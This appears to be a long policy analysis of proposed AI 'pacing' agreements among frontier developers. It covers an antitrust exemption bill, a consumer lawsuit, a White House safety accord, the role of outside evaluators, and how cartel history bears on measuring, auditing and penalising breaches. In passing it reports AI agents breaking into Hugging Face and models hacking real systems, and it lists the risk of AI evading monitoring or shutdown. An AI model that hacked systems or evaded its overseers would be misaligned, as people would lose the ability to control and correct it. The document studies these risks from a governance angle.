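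The bill covers six risks:

1. A hostile state such as China steals, copies, develops or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes its operators to lose control of it.
4. AI makes it much harder for its developer or the authorities to monitor, contain or shut it down.
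5. AI improves its own capabilities, or those of other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state.

The companies' "exclusive purpose" must be to reduce these risks, though the bill's definition allows other aims to play an insubstantial part. An agreement to slow AI down to protect jobs would therefore get no exemption, although Amodei lists economic disruption among AI's serious risks.

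The exemption is an affirmative defense, so companies can still face lawsuits. They would then have to prove that they qualify by showing that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. This gives them less certainty than the certificates of review that US exporters can obtain in advance.

The notice must describe the risk and the planned restriction, but the companies do not have to wait for a reply. The Justice Department must keep the notice from the public and can use it only to seek a court order against the agreement. A court could stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a hostile state take the lead.

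The bill gives officials no role in enforcing companies' promises to each other. It sets no penalty for a developer that secretly breaks a pacing agreement, and it does not require reports after the first notice.

The bill also leaves unclear how far an agreement could go against outsiders. Its protection for exchanging information expressly does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but the bill does not repeat this limit for pacing agreements. Price fixing would presumably fail the "exclusive purpose" test anyway, but a boycott is a harder case. If developers refused to let an outsider use their models because the outsider would not slow down, they might argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI to reduce a covered risk, and a court would have to decide.

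Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill.

### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

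He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
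3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. But he did not want to stop training models, and he thought that American companies could not safely slow down by more than their lead over China.

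The antitrust problem arises in the second step. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought government mediation of these conversations would be helpful but not essential. The Banks-Schiff bill goes further, since it would also protect agreements to limit development.

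Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed Amodei's general position within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

Altman disagreed about the waiver. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

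David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. This is a fair test of whether a company will make a sacrifice for safety, but a poor test of whether it would keep to a joint agreement, because a company that slows down alone gives up much more than one that slows down with its competitors.

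### Why a pacing agreement could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, which means a company cannot defend the agreement by showing that it had a good reason for making it.

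A pacing agreement might count as a limit on output, since the companies would be promising to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the risk depends on how the companies design it. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The scheme could take several forms:

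| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because the developers have no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each developer | Easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still halts another's work |
| Formal agreement | The developers, which make binding promises to each other | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |

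The features that would make a pause effective also increase the companies' legal risk. Firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties are all evidence that the companies have an agreement. A vague understanding is legally safer, but each company would have less reason to believe that the others were keeping to it.

The rule of reason might not protect the companies either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a disaster could harm many people who never bought their products. But a company that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys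 general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

### The claims in *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They subscribe to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

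The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies understood the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

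The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether an agreement exists. Several executives said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, but none of their statements sets a limit, a date or a way to check compliance. Companies can share an opinion without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because that work could have produced specific commitments, though it may have involved only technical discussions about safety.

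Damages could also be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs would need to show what their subscriptions would have been worth without the alleged agreement, and Japanese consumers lost their case against the oil companies on a similar question. OpenAI also announced a range of new products eleven days after the suit. This makes the loss to current subscribers harder to identify, although OpenAI may still have slowed work on its most capable models.

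The plaintiffs object to the companies making an agreement without an exemption from Congress, but not to their asking Congress for an exemption or for regulation. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in detail. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

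| Layer | Commitment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not hack other systems | The staff who run the controls |
| Internal review | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | A separate role for an internal team |
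| External review | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Board oversight | Receive reports from the staff and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | An independent committee of the company's board |

No government agency appears in the last column, and the accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Customers or investors might still sue a company that lied about its controls, but only under existing laws.

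The outside auditor is the most important check, because the other three layers depend on people inside the company or on its board. But the terms in webindia123's report do not specify how much access the auditor gets or whether it can publish its findings. Amodei proposed stronger access requirements, under which evaluators would work inside the company and examine training as well as finished models.

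The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Standards for audits are easier to defend under antitrust law than a limit on development, but Trump's signature did not exempt these meetings from that law. If the companies used them to agree on the pace of development, they would face the same legal problem as before.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sacks, who had argued about regulation all summer, reacted very differently to the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text is compatible with both views, since the signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

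### The dispute over an exemption

The case for an exemption is that no company can solve this problem alone. If one developer slows down and the others continue, it loses business and another company, perhaps a less careful one, still builds the dangerous systems. An exemption would let developers discuss the risks and make specific promises without being sued by their customers. *Buist* strengthens this argument whatever the court decides, because it shows that the legal threat is real.

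Felstead accepts much of this but opposes a general exemption. He suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge under the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance would probably be quicker than legislation, but it would not stop private suits. The American alkali exporters had relied on the FTC's lenient view of their cartel but still lost in court.

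Trump's officials distrusted the companies' motives. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning keeping competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

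Some critics of the industry also opposed an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of the competitors it wanted to slow down with, and was preparing to go public. A slowdown could protect its lead, which gives Anthropic a motive to support one. That motive does not show that the danger is exaggerated, and the leading company also gives up more sales by slowing down.

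Karpf's objection to the monitoring is stronger. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that support can report a violation but cannot make the company stop.

### Would smaller developers lose?

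Critics also feared that safety rules would shut out smaller developers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell generics. It objects particularly to restrictions on open-source models. Small companies that build on such models could lose access even if no rule applied to them directly.

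Amodei answered the general charge in an August post reproduced by The Code. He noted that SB 53, the California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would limit only the very best models and let companies that were catching up continue. Fortune (2026) reports his more general view that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains.

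Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of capability and improves by 12 points a quarter, while a challenger scores 70 and improves by 18. The challenger would catch up in five quarters. If a pacing agreement limited the best models to 8 points a quarter, the challenger would catch up in three. But the limit would then apply to the challenger too, so it could not use its faster progress to overtake the leader.

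Amodei is therefore right that such an agreement would help companies that are behind, but it would be less attractive to a company that hoped to win. Much would also depend on who decided which models counted as the best, and the Banks-Schiff bill does not require developers to give smaller companies a say.

### Amodei's proposal for legislation

In November, Amodei moved from asking for cooperation to outlining a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

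A law could avoid the antitrust problem. As Felstead had pointed out in June, companies that obey a legal duty to stop at a certain level of capability are not conspiring with each other. A law could also provide the penalties that Karpf found missing. But Congress would have to pass it, and Trump had said that the companies should police themselves.

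## How far the cartel record applies to AI developers

Whether developers agree to limit their pace or Congress orders them to, someone has to measure progress, check the figures, punish violations, deal with outsiders and adjust the terms when circumstances change. State-sanctioned cartels faced the same five tasks, and their experience is more applicable to some of these tasks than to others.

### What to measure

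Limits on physical equipment were the easiest for governments and cartels to check, because a firm can hardly hide a blast furnace or a cement kiln. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. Training an advanced model takes large data centers full of specialized chips, which developers buy or rent from a few companies.

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they run at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

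A cement kiln makes only clinker, but the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Counting a developer's chips therefore shows only the most training it could do. To find out how much it did, an inspector needs the developer's own records. It can also be unclear what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. Much of the computing may go into generating the attempts, which is similar to answering customers' questions. American officials had a comparable problem in the 1930s when deciding what counted as selling below cost.

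The pace of AI development is much harder to measure than computing power. The most detailed attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other assumptions gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well. If an agreement had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace, the main estimate would have shown a violation, but the company could have cited other reasonable estimates below the limit.

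METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. A cap on training compute could still slow progress, since models generally improve with more compute, but it would not directly limit the feedback that worried Amodei, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Japan's first round of cement cuts had a similar weakness, since most of the scrapped kilns were already idle.

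### Who reports and who checks

Cartels that relied on their members' figures sometimes received false ones, as Japan's Petroleum Association did. A developer's report can also be wrong by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside check was enough to expose the mistake.

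An outside review is limited by the access reviewers have. In October, three METR reviewers assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

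The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. These examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could test the company's reasoning and spot differences between the two versions, but they could not search its systems for evidence that neither version mentioned. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

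*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, without being able to veto publication of their risk analysis. For METR's assessment of pace, published in November, Anthropic also supplied information that public launches would not have revealed, namely scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them.

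Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the result. A public agency could handle such secrets much as Fides did for European cartels. The agency would examine each developer's records and publish only whether the developer had complied.

The wording of a company's own results also needs checking. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but said the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic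 gave METR the private version, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of an attempt to mislead. The disagreement over the threshold does show that the conclusion in a close case depends heavily on who makes the judgment.

The OpenAI dismissals raise the question of whether employees can speak freely to inspectors. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

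METR had published a detailed report on the break-in in August, so it evidently learned a great deal from OpenAI. The greater risk is to later investigations, because the three researchers feared that statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Workers who reported violations of the American recovery codes had no protection from dismissal for most of the codes' first year. A pacing agreement would need such protection from the start, and clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator. It would also need to allow for companies reorganizing the staff who prepare their reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes one such change.

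*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the industry and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic, and in May METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The lack of legal authority is the more serious problem, because even an evaluator willing to criticize a company cannot inspect records that the company refuses to show.

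### What punishes a breach

Firms stopped obeying the American recovery codes when they stopped expecting punishment, so a penalty has to be one that officials would use. The government could stop buying from a developer that breaks an agreement, restrict its supply of chips, refuse it a license, or leave the matter to public opinion.

Losing government contracts would hurt some developers more than others. Several states stopped buying Fords in 1933, but Ford kept its market share. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a reply in which Amodei listed Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon among the decisions that had hurt the company. A developer willing to accept such harm for one purpose may also accept it for another.

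Restricting chips seems a better sanction, since MITI's 1952 threat to ration raw cotton worked on mills that needed cotton to produce more. But chips don't get used up as cotton and coal do. Sumitomo's coal reserve would have lasted two months, whereas a developer cut off from new chips could keep using its existing ones for years. The sanction would limit expansion without stopping a training run already in progress. It would work faster against a developer that rents its computing power, if the government could order the owner to cut off access.

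A licensing system could affect a developer's revenue immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block the release of models that independent tests find too dangerous, with safeguards against political favoritism. The government has already shown it can act quickly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that export controls on two Anthropic models lasted 18 days. But a developer could keep using an unreleased model to build its successor, so a license would have to cover training and internal use too.

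Public reputation is probably the weakest sanction. The Blue Eagle lost its power once shoppers stopped caring about it, and an AI developer's customers have a reason to welcome a breach because it may give them a better model sooner. The four subscribers suing over an alleged slowdown want faster progress. Employees may care more, since over 1,200 signed a petition about pacing, but those who resign in protest lose access to evidence of a breach.

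An Austrian-style compensation scheme would charge a developer for each unit of computing above its cap. This works when the gain grows roughly in line with the excess, as it does for cement. A developer that expected a small excess to give it a lasting lead might decide it was worth paying.

### Developers outside the agreement

Entry by outsiders ended far more of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample than cheating did. This finding carries over to AI, where outsiders are already close behind. In testimony that Just Security cites, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, said American developers' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in cyber capabilities, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6–10 months behind closed ones in 2025 and 4–7 months behind by mid-2026.

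A simple calculation shows how little time this leaves. If members have a lead of L months and slow to a fraction r of their old pace, while outsiders continue at the old pace, the lead lasts

L/(1 − r)

months. With a lead of five months and members at half speed, outsiders catch up in ten months.

However, AI outsiders can depend on the members in a way that most cartel outsiders did not, because they can train their models on the answers of leading models, a method called distillation. A White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot had done this with Anthropic's Fable model. In the example, if slower American releases cut the outsiders' pace to 80 percent, the outsiders would need almost 17 months to catch up. The members gain this extra time only if they hold back access to their models, and they lose it if one of them releases a comparable model early.

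Compulsory membership could bring in developers subject to American law that would otherwise stay out. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, did not include SpaceXAI or any startup. But Congress cannot order a Chinese company to join, and import duties would do little against a model that people can download and copy. The main historical remedies for outsiders are therefore unlikely to work on foreign developers, which is why Amodei's plan ends with agreements between governments. No national cartel in this history offers a good precedent for such agreements.

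### Changing or ending the agreement

Agreements based on past conditions went wrong when conditions changed. Sumitomo's quota did not account for its new furnace, and Japan's second round of cement cuts continued into a construction boom. Most Japanese recession cartels avoided some of this by lasting a year or less. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes a similar approach for AI, amending antitrust law to permit safety-related limits on output through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

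The conditions for starting and stopping an agreement have to be specific. Felstead criticizes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but no measurable test for it. In steel, members could see demand recover and argue that the production cuts were no longer necessary, but AI developers have no comparable market signal that safety research has caught up.

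A company can change its own promises without anyone else's agreement. Critics of Anthropic say that the third version of its safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give sufficient assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Some flexibility is sensible when the technology changes, but members of a joint agreement would have little reason to trust a limit that one of them could rewrite.

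If every developer had to consent, any one of them could veto a tighter cap. An agency could set the cap after hearing from all of them, but the agreement would still need rules for leaving. Austrian law limited the notice period for leaving a cartel to six months. For AI, six months could be longer than the members' lead over outsiders, so a shorter period or a right to leave early in an emergency might be necessary.

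### An example with four developers

Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers each have 500,000 chips, which provide 365 million chip-hours a month if they run all the time. Each developer agrees to use at most 150 million of its monthly chip-hours for training and to send monthly reports to a government agency. One developer, A, secretly uses 200 million for training and records the extra 50 million as customer service.

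| Step | How the violation could appear | How it could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Suppliers' sales exceed A's declared stock | A trains only on declared chips, or rents more through another company |
| Monthly report | A's figures for training and customer service do not match its other records | A moves 50 million hours between categories, so its total is still correct |
| Electricity use | The bill is too high for the declared activity | Busy chips use power whether they train models or serve customers |
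| Inspection | An evaluator opens a job labeled customer service and finds training | The evaluator checks too few jobs or accepts A's definition of training |
| Employee reports | Someone on the training team contacts the agency | Staff fear dismissal or do not know how the company reported their work |
| New model | The model is surprisingly capable for its declared training compute | A credits better methods, or uses the model only internally |

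The first three checks would catch hidden chips but could all miss this violation. Inspection is a more promising way to detect it. If A divides the extra training into 100 jobs and evaluators examine a random 2 percent of all jobs, the chance that they examine at least one of A's is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If A uses ten larger jobs instead, the chance falls to 18 percent, so evaluators should prioritize the largest jobs. Both figures assume that evaluators recognize disguised training when they see it.

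The penalty needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the chance of detection. If A would gain $100 million by cheating, an 87 percent chance of detection deters it only if it would lose at least $115 million when caught. At 18 percent, the loss has to be about $550 million. How quickly the agency stops the cheating also matters. If A starts in January and the agency does not stop it until the end of March, A will have used 150 million extra chip-hours, equal to a full month's allowance.

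Publishing only the four developers' combined total would protect their secrets but would not expose A, whose false report keeps the total within the limit. The agency would have to inspect individual records.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a partial precedent for one evaluator working with four rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. The companies had no shared cap to exceed, so the pilot did not test whether they would report a violation honestly.

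### Where the comparison breaks down

Most cartels raised prices at their customers' expense, whereas a pacing agreement might make the public safer. This changes the members' incentives as well as the moral case. If a breach increases the chance of a disaster by r, and the disaster would cost the developer L, the compliance condition becomes

G ≤ p(F + V) + rL

The last term can deter even a breach that nobody would detect. But a developer that doubts the danger will set r near zero, and one that takes it seriously still counts only its own loss, which may be a small part of the total harm. The least worried member therefore needs the most monitoring. Customers could also lose from an agreement that delayed useful products without making them safer, so the results need checking even when the purpose is good.

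A single undetected breach could also do much more damage in AI than in a cartel. A cartel could tolerate a small excess, as Japan's oil refiners did, or deduct it from the next quota, as the steelmakers did with Sumitomo. Neither response suits a dangerous model. An agency could order a developer to delete the model, but the developer would keep what it had learned, and the harm might already have happened. A chance of detection high enough to deter most cheating in steel could therefore be too low for AI.

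The small number of leading developers makes monitoring easier. MITI's recommended cuts worked better in industries with few producers, and an agency could place staff inside four companies more easily than inside hundreds. But if one of four members leaves, the agreement stops covering a large part of the industry.

AI also changes faster than law usually does, whereas cement technology changed slowly. Just Security uses cybersecurity as a precedent, noting that Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing information 20 months after official guidance on the subject. If AI progresses at 1.9 times its earlier pace, which is METR's main estimate, 20 months would produce about as much progress as 38 months did before.

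These differences can also support a stronger role for the state. If one breach could be disastrous, voluntary access is too unreliable. Only a government can demand records, protect employees who report violations and impose serious penalties on domestic developers. An agency with technical staff could revise a cap faster than Congress could pass a new law.

This is a good argument for giving the state the job, but the record gives less reason to expect the state to do it well. The NRA had legal powers and still failed to punish most violators, while American officials learned little about export associations from their routine filings. The US government also wants its developers to stay ahead of China, so it may hesitate to penalize the leading developer. The German government had a similar conflict of interest in industries where it was both supervisor and producer.
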